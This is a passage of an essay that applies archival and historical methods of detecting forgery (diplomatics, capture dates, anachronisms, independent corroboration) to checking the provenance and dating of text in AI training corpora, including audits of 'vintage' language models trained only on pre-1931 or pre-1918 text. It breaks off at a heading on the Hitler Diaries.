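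A hyperlink differs from this bond because anyone can link to a judgment for any reason, whereas the bond comes from the case. But links between pages of the court's own site often follow the bond closely, and a corpus builder who shuffles the pages and discards the links destroys the bond. Part of the trouble is that archivists and AI specialists use the word "data" differently. Duranti observes in a talk on AI and archives that archivists use it for the smallest meaningful units of information in a record. AI specialists use it for organised information of any kind, factual or not.

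### Several ways to be false

Kastenhofer (2015), in *The logic of archival authenticity*, tests forgeries against the 2001 edition of ISO 15489, an international standard for managing records. The standard requires an authentic record to be what it purports to be, and to come from the stated person at the stated time. Different forgeries fail different combinations of these requirements. The table compares some of Kastenhofer's cases with two of Duranti's, the rewritten charter and the birth certificate.

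| Document | Stated maker correct? | Stated date correct? | Unaltered since? | Content true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter backdated by the office that made the grant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, apart from the date |
| Charter rewritten by its owner after a fire | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lincoln's pardon with one digit changed | Yes | No | No | The pardon was real |
| Birth certificate with a clerk's mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
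| Forged papers about Himmler's death | No | No | Yes | No |

The Lincoln document is a pardon for a soldier sentenced to death by court martial for desertion. Lincoln signed it on 14 April 1864. An amateur historian working at the US National Archives changed the year to 1865, which made the pardon look like one of Lincoln's last acts before he was shot at Ford's Theatre that evening. The archives put it on display. In 2011 an archivist noticed that the 5 was darker than the other digits.

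Forged papers in the UK National Archives, exposed in 2005, appeared to prove that the British government had assassinated Heinrich Himmler. The forger had tried to imitate the wording of similar records, but the paper and typeface were wrong for the period and gave the forgery away. A text file has no ink or paper, so changing a digit in it leaves no such physical evidence.

Web pages can be false in each of these ways. A company can publish a policy today and date it last year. A site's owner can rewrite a lost article from memory, or insert machine-written paragraphs into an old one and leave the original byline and date. An official page can contain a simple mistake, and a fake news site can be entirely false.

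Kastenhofer also describes chancery forgeries, which an institution's own staff produce using its normal forms. Since the form is correct, a critic can expose them only with information about how and why the office made them. A newspaper that publishes machine-written articles under invented staff bylines produces the same kind of forgery. The articles have the right address and template, so the evidence is in the newspaper's internal messages.

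John Drewe exploited trust in archives to sell paintings forged by John Myatt between 1986 and 1996. The paintings were imperfect, so Drewe forged invoices and letters to give them a false history and slipped these into files at the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum. Archivists watched more closely for people removing documents than for people adding them. A corpus builder who accepts everything from a list of respected sites can be fooled in the same way, because a guest contributor or a hacker may be able to add a page to one of those sites.

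An authority can also change a forgery's legal standing by accepting it. In 1358–59 Duke Rudolf IV of Austria commissioned a set of charters that included supposed grants by Julius Caesar and Nero. The poet Petrarch recognised them as forgeries almost at once, but Emperor Friedrich III confirmed them in 1453 and they became law. Duranti distinguishes legal authenticity, which a public authority confers, from diplomatic authenticity, which depends on correct form, and historical authenticity, which depends on true content. Friedrich's confirmation gave the charters legal authenticity, but the grants attributed to Caesar and Nero were still fictitious.

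### From charter to web page

Most parts of a charter have a rough counterpart on the web. The important difference is how hard they are to imitate. In the table, the forger is someone who controls the site that publishes the page.

| Part of a web page's record | Counterpart in a charter | What it supports | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server response | Parchment and ink | How the server described the file and when it said the file last changed | Almost nothing, since the owner sets the headers |
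| Address | Name of the issuing office | Which domain the page came from | A few dollars for a lookalike or expired domain; high for restricted endings such as .gov |
| Page template | Layout and set formulas | The page resembles the site's other pages | Minutes, by copying the page's code |
| Site history | Other documents from the same chancery | The site existed earlier and had certain habits | High if the old captures do not exist, but a buyer of an expired domain inherits them |
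| Incoming links | Mentions in other people's records | Other sites knew of the address by a certain date | Low for new links; high for links in old captures |
| Edit history | Registry entries and annotations | The order and time of changes, as the host recorded them | Almost nothing on one's own site; high on a platform that somebody else runs |
| Stored crawl file | Copy in an independent public register | A server returned this content at the capture date | Low for a loose file; high for a file in a public archive with many copies |

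Items the publisher controls are easy to fake. It is harder to fake items that depend on other people having recorded something at the time, because a forger can't go back and get them to record it.

Even details that are easy to fake can expose a careless forger when they disagree. Many publishing systems number their articles in sequence. Suppose an article dated May 2019 is number 48,210, and crawlers first captured numbers 48,209 and 48,211 in 2024. Someone probably created the article in 2024 and backdated it. The site may instead have moved to new software that renumbered everything, but then hundreds of other old articles should show the same jump. Sickel's method works well here because the captures of one large site can easily outnumber Mabillon's two hundred documents.

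The public registers of Roman municipalities are an older precedent for the stored crawl file than the charter is. Officials copied private agreements into these registers, and Duranti notes that the register copy could be more reliable than the original because a public procedure had produced it. A crawler's copy of a page can likewise be better evidence than the live page, which its owner can change at any time.

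### What a crawl file contains

Web archives usually store their captures in WARC (Web ARChive) files. A WARC file is a series of records. When a crawler fetches a page, it can save one record of the request and another of the response. Each record starts with a few lines of plain text that give the address, the capture time, an identifier and usually a hash of the content. In a response record, the server's headers and the page's code follow.

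Common Crawl packs many thousands of captures into each file and publishes an index that gives the file name and position of every page. An auditor can use this index to trace a paragraph in a training corpus back to the original response, including the links and hidden dates that text extraction removed. Common Crawl also publishes text files, which are smaller and more convenient but omit the page's code.

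The capture date is useful because the crawler sets it and the page's author doesn't. If Common Crawl stored a page in June 2019, every word in that stored copy existed by June 2019. The date printed on the page gives no such assurance. Most publishing software lets a writer enter any date, and some sites regularly put new dates on old articles to make them look fresh. (Library catalogues have dating problems of their own.)

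A capture from before late 2022 therefore rules out ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November that year, and every later model. It doesn't quite guarantee a human writer, because GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and people were already using machine translation and programs that reworded articles. But Visokay and colleagues found almost no machine-written text on the web before 2022, so an early capture is strong evidence of human writing and is easy to check.

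When text first appears in a later capture, the captures show only the interval in which it was added. Suppose a crawler stored a travel page in March 2021 without a paragraph about a ferry, and again in August 2023 with it. ChatGPT was released between those dates, so the captures can't show whether a person or a machine wrote the paragraph. The paragraph may also be older than the page, if someone copied it from a guidebook. The lack of an early capture proves very little, because crawlers miss many pages.

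When someone views an archived page in a browser, the archive's software rebuilds it from separately stored parts and may combine text captured in 2018 with a script or picture captured in 2021. Duranti's distinction between the stored record and the manifested record, which is what appears on the screen, applies here. Each stored response has its own capture date, so an auditor should take the text from the stored response rather than from the screen.

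### Hashes and trusted timestamps

A WARC file is easy to make at home, and its maker can enter any capture date. To trust a file, an auditor needs some assurance that it is the one the archive produced, which hashes help provide.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long in the widely used SHA-256 format. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. An auditor can therefore check that a downloaded copy is intact by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the archive published.

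Any change to a page's data changes its hash, so a page with a visitor counter may get a new hash at every visit even though the article hasn't changed. The text extracted from a page also has a different hash from the page itself. A builder who wants to check both the raw response and the extracted text needs a separate hash for each.

A hash also doesn't record a date. Someone who alters a file can compute a new hash, so the original hash has to be stored where the forger can't reach it. A trusted timestamp solves this. The builder sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result. The authority never sees the file. Anyone can later verify the signature to confirm that the file existed by that time.

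A builder can cover a whole collection of pages with one timestamp. Software hashes the pages, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash remains, which the builder then timestamps. A billion pages need about 30 rounds, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. To prove later that a particular page was included, the builder needs only the page, the timestamp and about 30 other hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

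Blockchains offer a similar service by keeping hashes in a shared ledger that is hard to rewrite. Duranti's assessment of them applies to timestamps in general. A registered hash shows that a record existed before its registration and has not changed since. It doesn't show that the record was authentic when registered, because someone could have registered a forgery. It also doesn't preserve the record's links to related records, so the archival bond is lost. Signed provenance records are meant to supply some of the missing information about origin.

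A timestamp can't show that a file existed before it was stamped. If an archive timestamps a 2019 crawl file today, it proves only that the file exists today. Evidence for the 2019 date has to come from the chain of custody: who has held the file, whether other people downloaded copies at the time, and whether those copies match.

### Custody inside the corpus

Hilary Jenkinson, who wrote a classic manual on archives, thought that unbroken custody made forgery practically impossible. Kastenhofer replies that custody has seldom been unbroken. Duranti (2003) calls physical custody "an elusive concept" for digital records. Opening a digital record assembles a new copy from stored parts, so there is no original to guard. Duranti concludes that the authenticity of digital records is always an inference from circumstantial evidence, such as metadata, access logs and the rules of the system that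 held them.

Duranti's rule for copying is more practical. A copying process should either leave a record unchanged or make identifiable changes, with a note of who made them and when. Text extraction could meet this standard. If a builder records the software version and settings, an auditor can run the same software on the same WARC record and compare the result with the corpus, rather than take the builder's word for what happened. Filtering and the removal of duplicates could also meet it if the builder logs which pages each step removed.

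### Where the comparison with charters breaks down

Diplomatics assumes that documents come from institutions with settled procedures. Duranti warned in 1989 that the formality of old bureaucracies had declined in modern ones, and that studying form may reveal little about personal documents, such as an amateur photograph or a mother's message. By 1995 Duranti thought electronic systems had produced "the sloppiest records creation ever". Bruno Delmas, a professor of diplomatics in Paris, writes in *Manifesto for a Contemporary Diplomatics* that medieval archives and current records have, on the face of it, nothing in common.

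Courts, parliaments, patent offices and scientific journals publish numbered documents in standard formats, as steps in known procedures. Someone forging a judgment would need a plausible case number, a hearing date and a place on the court's own lists, besides the text itself. Most web pages, such as recipe blogs, don't follow a set procedure, so tests of form are useful for only a fairly small part of the web. Capture dates and hashes work equally well for a judgment and a recipe.

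Set formulas are a bigger problem, because language models are very good at reproducing them. Medieval notaries learned to write documents from formularies, which were collections of rules and model texts. A language model has learned from a far larger collection and can also fill in the names. Suppose 95 percent of genuine council notices follow the standard wording, but only 5 percent of forgeries do. Correct wording then multiplies the odds that a notice is genuine by 95/5, or 19. If language models raise the share of forgeries with correct wording to 95 percent, the multiplier falls to 1 and the wording provides no evidence.

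This weakens a method that was always better at exposing forgeries than at proving documents genuine. Mabillon accepted that absolute certainty was impossible, and Kastenhofer compares the method to Karl Popper's account of science, in which a hypothesis survives tests but is never finally proved. Passing easy tests is only weak evidence that a document is genuine.

Completeness of form was also one of Duranti's two grounds for reliability. If anyone can produce a complete form without effort, a reader has to judge reliability almost entirely on the other ground, control over the procedure of creation. The reader usually can't see that procedure from the page.

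### Do AI-made records need a new theory?

Some archivists think that the theory itself will have to change. Yeo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the future(s) of archival theory and practice*, cites Colavizza and colleagues and Lappin for the suggestion that archivists may need to reconsider provenance and original order, the principles by which they keep records together. Mordell and others go further, suggesting that AI may change ideas of what a record is. One possible reason is that Duranti's definition requires a physical or juridical person (a human being or a body such as a company) to create or receive the document. A language model is neither, as Mordell notes in the title of *Neither physical nor juridical persons* (2021).

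Yeo is not convinced. AI makes forgeries easier to produce and harder to detect, so archivists may need new methods, but a fake that a model makes is false in the same sense as any other. Yeo seems right about the meaning of authenticity. Machine-made forgeries fit in the table above without a new column, and the definition of a record covers text that a model writes and a company receives and keeps.

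Reliability is harder to judge. Yeo mentions that software can now write the minutes of online meetings, and that any human check of them is optional. Under ISO 15489, reliable records should come from people with direct knowledge of the facts, or from "instruments routinely used within the business". A program that transcribes a meeting is arguably such an instrument, like a cash register. A program that summarises the meeting also selects what to treat as important, and may add a decision that nobody took. The standard was not written with either kind of program in mind. *Representation and Authenticity in AI Generated, Curated, and Mediated Archives* (Riter, Mehra and colleagues, 2025) still lists the evidential foundations of AI-generated archives among the questions that need investigation. Until archivists settle the question, it is sensible to keep the recording of any meeting whose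 minutes were written by a machine.

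## Dating a text by what it could not have known

A forger can copy a document's form perfectly and still include an anachronism, a mention of something that did not exist on the supposed date. Checking for anachronisms requires no seal, signature or record of custody, so it works even when a corpus builder has only the extracted text.

### Valla's case against the Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is a forged charter in which the Roman emperor Constantine, newly baptised and cured of leprosy by Pope Sylvester, gives the pope Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Somebody, probably in the papal chancery, wrote it in the eighth century, though a genuine charter would date from the early fourth. Almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it.

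In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla attacked the Donation of Constantine in a treatise that Christopher Coleman later translated into English as *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (Valla, 1922). Valla had a political interest in the question, since he was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was disputing Italian territory with Pope Eugenius IV.

In the charter, Constantine acts together with "all our satraps", the Senate and the nobles. Satraps governed provinces of the Persian empire. Valla cited the title as one sign of forgery, because he had never read of a satrap in a Roman council or province.

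Another anachronism is the charter's inclusion of Constantinople among four great church seats ranked below the pope. Constantine supposedly issued the charter within days of his baptism, when the town on that site was still called Byzantium and had no such seat. The charter later describes his plan to build a city there and name it after himself.

Valla also objected to the forger's explanation of "diadem" as a crown of purest gold and gems. According to Valla, a diadem was a band of coarse cloth or perhaps silk, and kings of his own day added the gold and gems.

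The argument about Constantinople is the best of these because the charter itself supplies both halves of the contradiction. The argument about satraps depends on how widely Valla had read, since his evidence is that he had never met the word in a Roman setting. At least one of his objections is probably mistaken. He mocked the word *banna*, which he could not find in any Latin he knew, but it may have been a copyist's error, since the text of the charter that Coleman prints beside the treatise has *banda*, meaning banners.

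Valla had worked from a shortened version of the text in a medieval collection of church law. In *La Donatio Constantini e L'oratio del Valla a Confronto*, Boba (1990) stresses that the Donation is only the final part of a longer medieval text. An anachronism in a copy counts against the original only if the original also contained it.

Unusual words can also show when a forger was at work. Valla used one such word to rule out a fourth-century date for the charter, and the same word later helped to place it in the eighth century. According to the later research summarised in Coleman's introduction, Italian documents of the eighth century use *banda* for a military standard, *synclitus* for the Senate and *satraps* for Roman officials. Some of the charter's usages seem peculiar to the papal chancery under Stephen II and Paul I, and one passage closely resembles a letter Paul wrote in 757.

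### What one slip proves

A text cannot be older than the newest thing it mentions. One secure anachronism is enough to disprove a claimed date, however many other details are right. An anachronism is secure only if it was in the original text, not introduced in a later copy, and the critic is sure that the word or fact was unavailable on the claimed date.

Finding no anachronism is much weaker evidence than finding one, and how weak depends on the forger. Suppose a given kind of forger lets at least one anachronism through with probability *d*, and genuine texts never contain any. Finding none then multiplies the odds that the date is right by 1/(1 − *d*). That factor is 10 for a careless forger with *d* = 0.9, but only about 1.1 for a careful one with *d* = 0.1.

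The absence of a telltale word is also stronger evidence of an early date in a long text than in a short one. If later texts contain the word once in every 5,000 words on average, and its occurrences fall at random, a later page of 500 words has about a 90 percent chance of not containing it. For a later book of 50,000 words, that chance is almost zero.

### Models that must not know the future

Some developers now run this test on billions of words. They are building "vintage" language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, for experiments that wouldn't work with a modern model because its training data already contains the answers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A positive result would be worthless if the training text included even one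 physics lecture from 1920.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presents a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The model's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a comparison model of the same design, trained on modern web pages. The modern model did better on tests of knowledge, but about half of its lead disappeared when the team dropped questions that nobody could have answered in 1930.

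Levine and colleagues built a classifier to keep later writing out of the corpus. It scores each document for anachronistic n-grams, or short sequences of words. Sequences are more useful than single words because "second", "world" and "war" were all ordinary words in 1925, but "the Second World War" would be suspicious in a document from that year.

The filter missed some documents. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his laws. It dated the Emergency Banking Act to 1935 instead of 1933, but a model with a 1930 cutoff should not have been able to name the law at all. The 13-billion-parameter version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

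Levine and colleagues describe several ways modern information can get into a supposedly old text. A library catalogue may give a modern document an old date. A genuinely old book may come with a modern introduction or footnotes. The transcription may also add modern facts. Every text from before 1931 started on paper, so software has to read the scans. Traditional software makes so many mistakes that, for the same computing power, a model trained on its output reaches only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises that to 70 percent. Newer systems, which use a language model to read the image, are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts. The builder has to choose between a transcription with more errors and one that may contain modern facts.

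They also measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprise, calculated in bits per byte, is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. That is reassuring about the corpus as a whole, but an average over thousands of events can hide a few that were described in the training data.

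### Auditing a Polish corpus that stops at 1918

The most fully documented audit of this kind is in *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026). Kocur assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918 and trained three small models on them. Nearly all the text is machine-read scans from the Internet Archive, mostly of newspapers and magazines. A small part is clean transcriptions from Wolne Lektury, an online library of literature that modernises the spelling. Kocur ran the audit before training, so none of the documents it removed were used to train the models.

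The audit centers on a list of marker words that should not occur before 1919. Kocur first tested the candidates against words that sound modern but aren't, such as *telefon*, which appears legitimately in 72,719 documents of the collection, and *aeroplan*, which appears in 6,391. Kocur then read the candidates in context and rejected most of them. *Stalin* was a surname in the press of 1914. The Polish words for tank, airfield and aeroplane were all in use by 1918, and Bolsheviks and soviets were in the news in 1917. Even "Polska Rzeczpospolita Ludowa", which looks like the name of the post-war communist state, appeared in political agitation of 1905–07.

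The words that remained include *hitler*, *gestapo*, *kołchoz* (a Soviet collective farm) and the stem of the word for "interwar". Kocur added signs of modern publishing, such as ISBNs and copyright notices.

Spelling was another signal. Nineteenth-century printers could write the Polish for "commission" as *komisya* or *komisja*, but rules issued in 1918 made *-cja* the only standard ending. In leaks that Kocur had confirmed, 88 to 100 percent of such words had the modern ending, but the share was just as high in many genuine old newspapers. In Lwów, *Gazeta Lwowska* used the modern ending 5 percent of the time and *Dziennik Polski* 98 percent. Kocur therefore used spelling only to confirm other evidence.

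| Evidence | When Kocur removed the document | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong marker, such as *gestapo* | Always | 450 |
| Sign of modern publishing, such as an ISBN | Always | 900 |
| Unreliable marker, such as *internet* or a web address | Only if at least half the endings were modern | 1,532 |
| Years after 1918 in phrases such as "in the year 1925" | Two years and at least 80 percent modern endings, or three years and at least 20 percent | 525 |
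| Wolne Lektury's catalogue | Interwar works, and later translations that Kocur had checked by hand | 277 |
| Internet Archive's records | Scans from its lending collections | 13 |

The audit removed 3,733 documents, or 2.47 percent of the collection by size. This total includes duplicates and a few manual removals, and counts documents that failed several tests only once.

Web addresses count as unreliable evidence of a text's age because digital libraries stamp them on scans of old pages. Dates are also unreliable, because software can misread them and old texts can mention future years. Orgelbrand's nineteenth-century encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the software had misread 1289. A loan agreement of 1908 ran until 1968, a canal act of 1911 included estimates from 1923 onwards, and a comic story of 1905 was set in 1953. Kocur put 249 documents that had several late years but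 mostly old spelling on a public review list and kept them in the corpus.

The audit also had fewer dates to check than the original pages contained. An earlier cleaning step had dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, mainly from tables and price lists, which removed 47 percent of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029. A builder who wants to date documents by their contents should do so before cleaning them.

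### A modern book with no modern words

A word list cannot catch a modern edition that contains none of the listed words. Kocur therefore looked up the 3,978 Internet Archive documents that had not come through Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from the archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright, and 27 were uploads by members of the public with no statement of rights. None of these 40 had a suspicious date in the catalogue. Kocur removed the 13 scans and kept the uploads, which had passed every content test.

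Kocur then reread samples from the places where the rules were weakest and found one more real leak, a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920. It contained two late dates, but only 68 percent of its endings were modern, just short of what the rule required.

The audit reduced the number of documents containing *hitler* from 331 to zero. Because it removed documents for containing that word, the drop shows that the software followed Kocur's instructions, but not that the later text was gone. A better check used fourteen later words that Kocur had never searched for, including those for penicillin, radar and helicopter. For the largest model, these words were about as surprising (4.00 bits per byte) as the words on the filter's list (3.95), and far more surprising than period words such as those for telegraph and horse cab (0.89). For Bielik, a modern Polish model, the filter's words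 and the period words were about equally predictable, at 1.26 and 1.39.

The model's answers also suggest real ignorance. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described it as the collapse of a building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating it as a union of royal houses.

Some later text still got through, and Kocur found it in the cleanest part of the corpus, Wolne Lektury, which classifies a book by the period of the original work. A modern translation of an old novel therefore counts as old. At least 90 such documents are certainly too late, including eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. They make up 0.04 percent of the whole corpus. Adding every translation whose translator lived past 1918, and every other work whose author did, raises the figure to 0.38 percent, which is an upper limit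 for this source.

Those percentages look small because Wolne Lektury supplies only about 0.7 percent of the corpus. They amount to roughly 6 percent and 54 percent of Wolne Lektury. No such estimate exists for the scans, which make up nearly all the rest of the corpus. Kocur says that later text without modern words or dates could remain in them.

### Stamps, serials and the 1913 model

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, had similar trouble with 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. The scans contained ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donor notes that the libraries had added later. The researchers removed these, along with web addresses and publishers' details. An earlier project's model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google".

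A stamp is fairly harmless because it contains little history. Serials did more damage, because the catalogue may give only the first year of a journal or yearbook that runs for decades. When the finished model correctly dated the Czechoslovak republic to 1918, Luo and colleagues traced the likely source to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which started in 1882. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the *Journal of the House of Representatives* was dated 1789 in the corpus.

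In these cases the model revealed what the filters had missed. Luo and colleagues tested this systematically with 1,744 questions about historical events. They counted an answer about an event after the cutoff as a leak if it included correct details that were not in the question. When a stricter rule also required the right year, no model leaked on more than 0.1 percent of later events. Without that requirement, the highest rate was 0.9 percent, for talkie.

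Low rates like these are weaker evidence of a clean corpus than they seem. Under the strict rule, the best version of the 1913 model answered only 6.2 percent of questions about events before its cutoff, which its training should have prepared it to answer. A model that retains so little of its training text will also fail to reproduce most of what leaked in from later sources. Talkie scored zero on later events under the strict rule, even though its developers had found that it could produce some information about the Second World War.

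Later language can also enter after the main training, when developers teach a model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers, and an early version wrote in the numbered lists popular on websites. Luo and colleagues avoided this by taking answers from old documents and requiring every word of an answer, apart from common function words, to appear in its source passage. They thus used the anachronism test as a rule for writing answers, though a modern model still wrote some of the questions.

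### Dating by frequency

Most changes in language have no clear starting date. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, compare two explanations of why blood flows. In a medical textbook of 1888, the heartbeat is "the real cause of the flow"; in a modern language model's explanation, the heart's contraction is "the primary driver". Every word in the second version existed in 1888, but "primary driver" is rare before 1960, while "real cause" was much more common in the nineteenth century. The newer phrase also avoids suggesting that there is only one cause.

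A list of forbidden words would miss this, so Underwood and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate dates from many small differences at once. They took 66,000 passages from 4,325 human-written texts, with the same number from each decade between 1700 and the 2020s. The classifier assigns probabilities across 36 ten-year periods. Training penalizes near misses less than distant ones, because the target is a bell curve centred on the true date with a standard deviation of 15 years.

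The classifier's error for a single passage was 16.7 years on texts from 1831 to 1930 that were not in its training data, by a measure that also penalises vague estimates. That is too large to prove any one document inauthentic. If a letter is supposedly from 1880 and the classifier dates it to 1907, the letter may just be a little ahead of its time. Underwood and colleagues therefore compare each passage with genuine ones of similar length from within ten years of the claimed date, and check whether its estimated date is unusual for that group. This comparison is much more reliable across hundreds of passages from one source.

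The classifier was built to judge how well language models imitate the past. Its results suggest that imitations are becoming harder to catch by their date. When asked to write as someone from a given year between 1831 and 1930, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced text that the classifier dated 79 years too late on average. For GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, the average was 4 years. The average for the older GPT-4.1 fell from 27.5 years to 2.9 after training on just 340 examples based on period books.

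The imitations still exaggerated the past, the opposite of the errors Valla found. Some of the models' characters said "thee" and "thou" where real characters of the time would not have, and women became too pious. A separate classifier for machine authorship could still distinguish most models' prose from genuine period prose, but it also largely failed to detect the retrained GPT-4.1.

### Pages from the recent past

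Suppose a builder wants only text from before 2020 and finds a page dated May 2019. A reference to ChatGPT would show that at least part of the page was written later. So would a sentence left over from a chatbot's reply, such as one that begins "As an AI language model". A builder could list such phrases for each major model by comparing pages captured before and after its release.

The list would need the same calibration as Kocur's. Researchers discussed AI language models before any chatbot called itself one, just as Polish newspapers discussed telephones. Some words attributed to chatbots were already common and only became more common, which makes them evidence of the "primary driver" kind. People also pick up phrases from the chatbots they use, so a phrase that spread after a model's release may date a page without showing that a model wrote it.

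Later knowledge can date a web page in the same way. A page written in 2019 can mention the Tokyo Olympics planned for 2020, as the canal act of 1911 mentioned 1923. But it cannot report that the Games took place in 2021 or use the name Covid-19, which the World Health Organization announced in February 2020.

Even a well-established anachronism may have an innocent explanation. An editor may have added a paragraph to an old article without changing the date. The site may have added a 2026 copyright line or a sidebar of current headlines to an older page. A page that its owner keeps updating may still carry the date of its first version. The builder should find out which part of the page is later than its stated date before deciding whether to drop all of it. A capture date, if there is one, provides a check that does not depend on the wording.

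Imitation is the harder problem. In one experiment, Kocur gave the modern model Bielik an opening line that introduced the text as coming from a Polish newspaper of 1905, in the spelling of the time. None of its 64 continuations contained a marker word. They used the modern *-cja* ending about 97 percent of the time, but *Dziennik Polski*, a real newspaper of the period, used it about as often. After Kocur showed Bielik four genuine passages with the old spelling, Bielik's rate fell to about 45 percent.

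A model told to imitate 2019 has an easier job, because it has read a great deal of text from that year and English has changed very little since. The classifier in *Chronologic* works in ten-year periods, so it has little chance of separating 2019 from 2026. Many pages, such as a recipe for lentil soup, also need no fact from after 2019. If the subject is more likely to reveal a later date, the person instructing the model can search the text for words that came into use after 2019 before posting it.

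Someone who fills an archive with invented old articles is much more likely to be caught than someone who plants one. If each backdated page has a 2 percent chance of containing an anachronism, and the chances are independent, a set of 200 pages will contain at least one 98 percent of the time. But if the pages all come from a single careful instruction, the chances are not independent, because the pages will tend to avoid the same mistakes.

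Vintage models, which are trained on old text, show the limit of this test. Kocur's largest model can write a newspaper column today, but it had read almost nothing written after 1918, and none of its 64 sample continuations contained a marker word. A future model trained only on text up to 2019 could similarly fill a website with pages that contain almost nothing too recent for their stated date.

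## Corroboration, copied testimony and forged comparison samples

A page can have the right form, contain nothing too recent for its date, and still be invented. The natural next step is to check whether other pages report the same thing. Historians accept agreement as evidence only when the witnesses are independent. Bernheim's textbook and Langlois and Seignobos's manual both give this rule, and the manual adds that one observation reproduced by a hundred authors is still one observation.

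### Marbot's night on the Danube

The French historian Marc Bloch illustrated the rule with the memoirs of Marbot, an officer in Napoleon's army. Marbot described crossing the flooded Danube by boat on the night of 7 May 1809 and capturing some Austrians on the far bank. Two contemporaries, General Pelet and the Count of Ségur, told a similar story. But Ségur had read Pelet and mostly copied him, and Pelet was a friend of Marbot's who had no doubt heard the story from him. All three accounts therefore came from one witness, Marbot himself.

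Records that didn't depend on Marbot contradicted him. Army reports put the Austrian corps on the other side of the river that night, and Napoleon's letters show that the flood had not yet begun. Marbot did not mention the crossing when he applied for promotion in June.

Bloch's other example comes from the trial of the Templars, a medieval religious order. Men from different houses of the order confessed to the same atrocities when one inquisitor questioned them, but confessions from men of the same house differed when different inquisitors questioned them. Bloch concluded that the inquisitor was dictating the answers. An auditor who suspects that a language model supplied the details of a story can run a similar test by asking several models for the story, several times each. If the details stay the same within each model but differ between models, they probably come from the models.

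Real witnesses stand in different places and notice different things. Langlois and Seignobos therefore give more weight to two accounts that agree on a few points but differ in most respects than to two that match throughout.

### Ten pages or one

Suppose ten pages make the same claim, and each page on its own would triple the odds that the claim is true. If the pages are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If all ten derive from one model's output, together they only triple the odds. A claim that started at 1,000 to 1 against would end up at about 59 to 1 in favour in the first case and about 333 to 1 against in the second.

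Usually nobody knows which case applies, and even a small chance of a common origin makes a big difference. Say that an independent page would make the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and that there is a chance *c* that all ten pages repeat a single source with those same probabilities. The odds are then multiplied by

(0.6*c* + 0.6¹⁰(1 − *c*)) / (0.2*c* + 0.2¹⁰(1 − *c*))

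| Chance of a common origin | Ten agreeing pages multiply the odds by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 |
| 0.1% | 33 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 100% | 3 |

The drop is so steep because ten independent pages would all make the same false claim only about once in ten million cases, so agreement on a false claim is much more likely to come from copying. Adding more pages doesn't help. With a 1 percent chance of a common origin, a hundred pages that all make the claim multiply the odds by only 3, because a hundred independent pages would almost never all agree. An auditor gains much more from showing that two of the pages are independent than from finding another ninety.

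### Tracing copies by their mistakes

Editors of ancient texts had to solve the same problem, since most of their manuscripts were copies of copies. Suppose eighteen manuscripts of a work have one wording and two have another. If seventeen of the eighteen were copied from the eighteenth, all eighteen count as only one source for the majority wording.

Editors compare mistakes to find out which manuscripts were copied from others. Shared correct readings don't help, because two copyists can both get a word right simply because it was right in the original. Several copyists are very unlikely to introduce the same errors in the same places, so manuscripts that share such errors must descend from each other or from a lost copy that already had them. The editor groups the manuscripts into families, draws a family tree, and sets aside any copy whose source survives before comparing the branches.

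The method works on web pages too. If a bridge opened in 1878 and ten pages give the year as 1887, the ten pages probably have a common source. The mistake has to be unusual, since many people can make the same common spelling error independently. Similarities can also be coincidental. Bloch mentions two Italian-born religious orders, the Jesuates and the Jesuits. Both founders turned to religion after reading lives of saints and died on a 31 July, and popes named Clement dissolved both orders. A critic with only those facts might decide that one founder was a garbled copy of the other.

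Two pages can share a mistake because the same language model wrote both, even if neither publisher ever saw the other's page. The mistake may have started with the model or with an earlier page that the model learned it from. Either way, the two pages count as one source.

### Why removing duplicates misses paraphrases

To find near-duplicates, software typically divides the number of short word runs that two pages share by the number of different runs in both together, and treats pages above a set threshold as copies. Consider these two sentences:

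- The stone bridge opened in 1887 after a flood carried off the ferry.
- A flood swept away the ferry, and in 1887 the town replaced it with a bridge of stone.

The two versions share no three-word sequence, so the software would score them as unrelated, even though both have the wrong year. A model can produce a thousand such versions from one page, and a corpus builder who has removed duplicates may still keep them all.

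A program that compares pages by meaning would group the two sentences, but it would also group two reports by people who had each watched the bridge open. Deleting one of those reports would remove real corroboration. To tell the cases apart, the builder has to compare the incidental details in the pages, the order of those details, and the errors they contain. This is slow and probably practical only for important claims.

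### The Hitler Diaries

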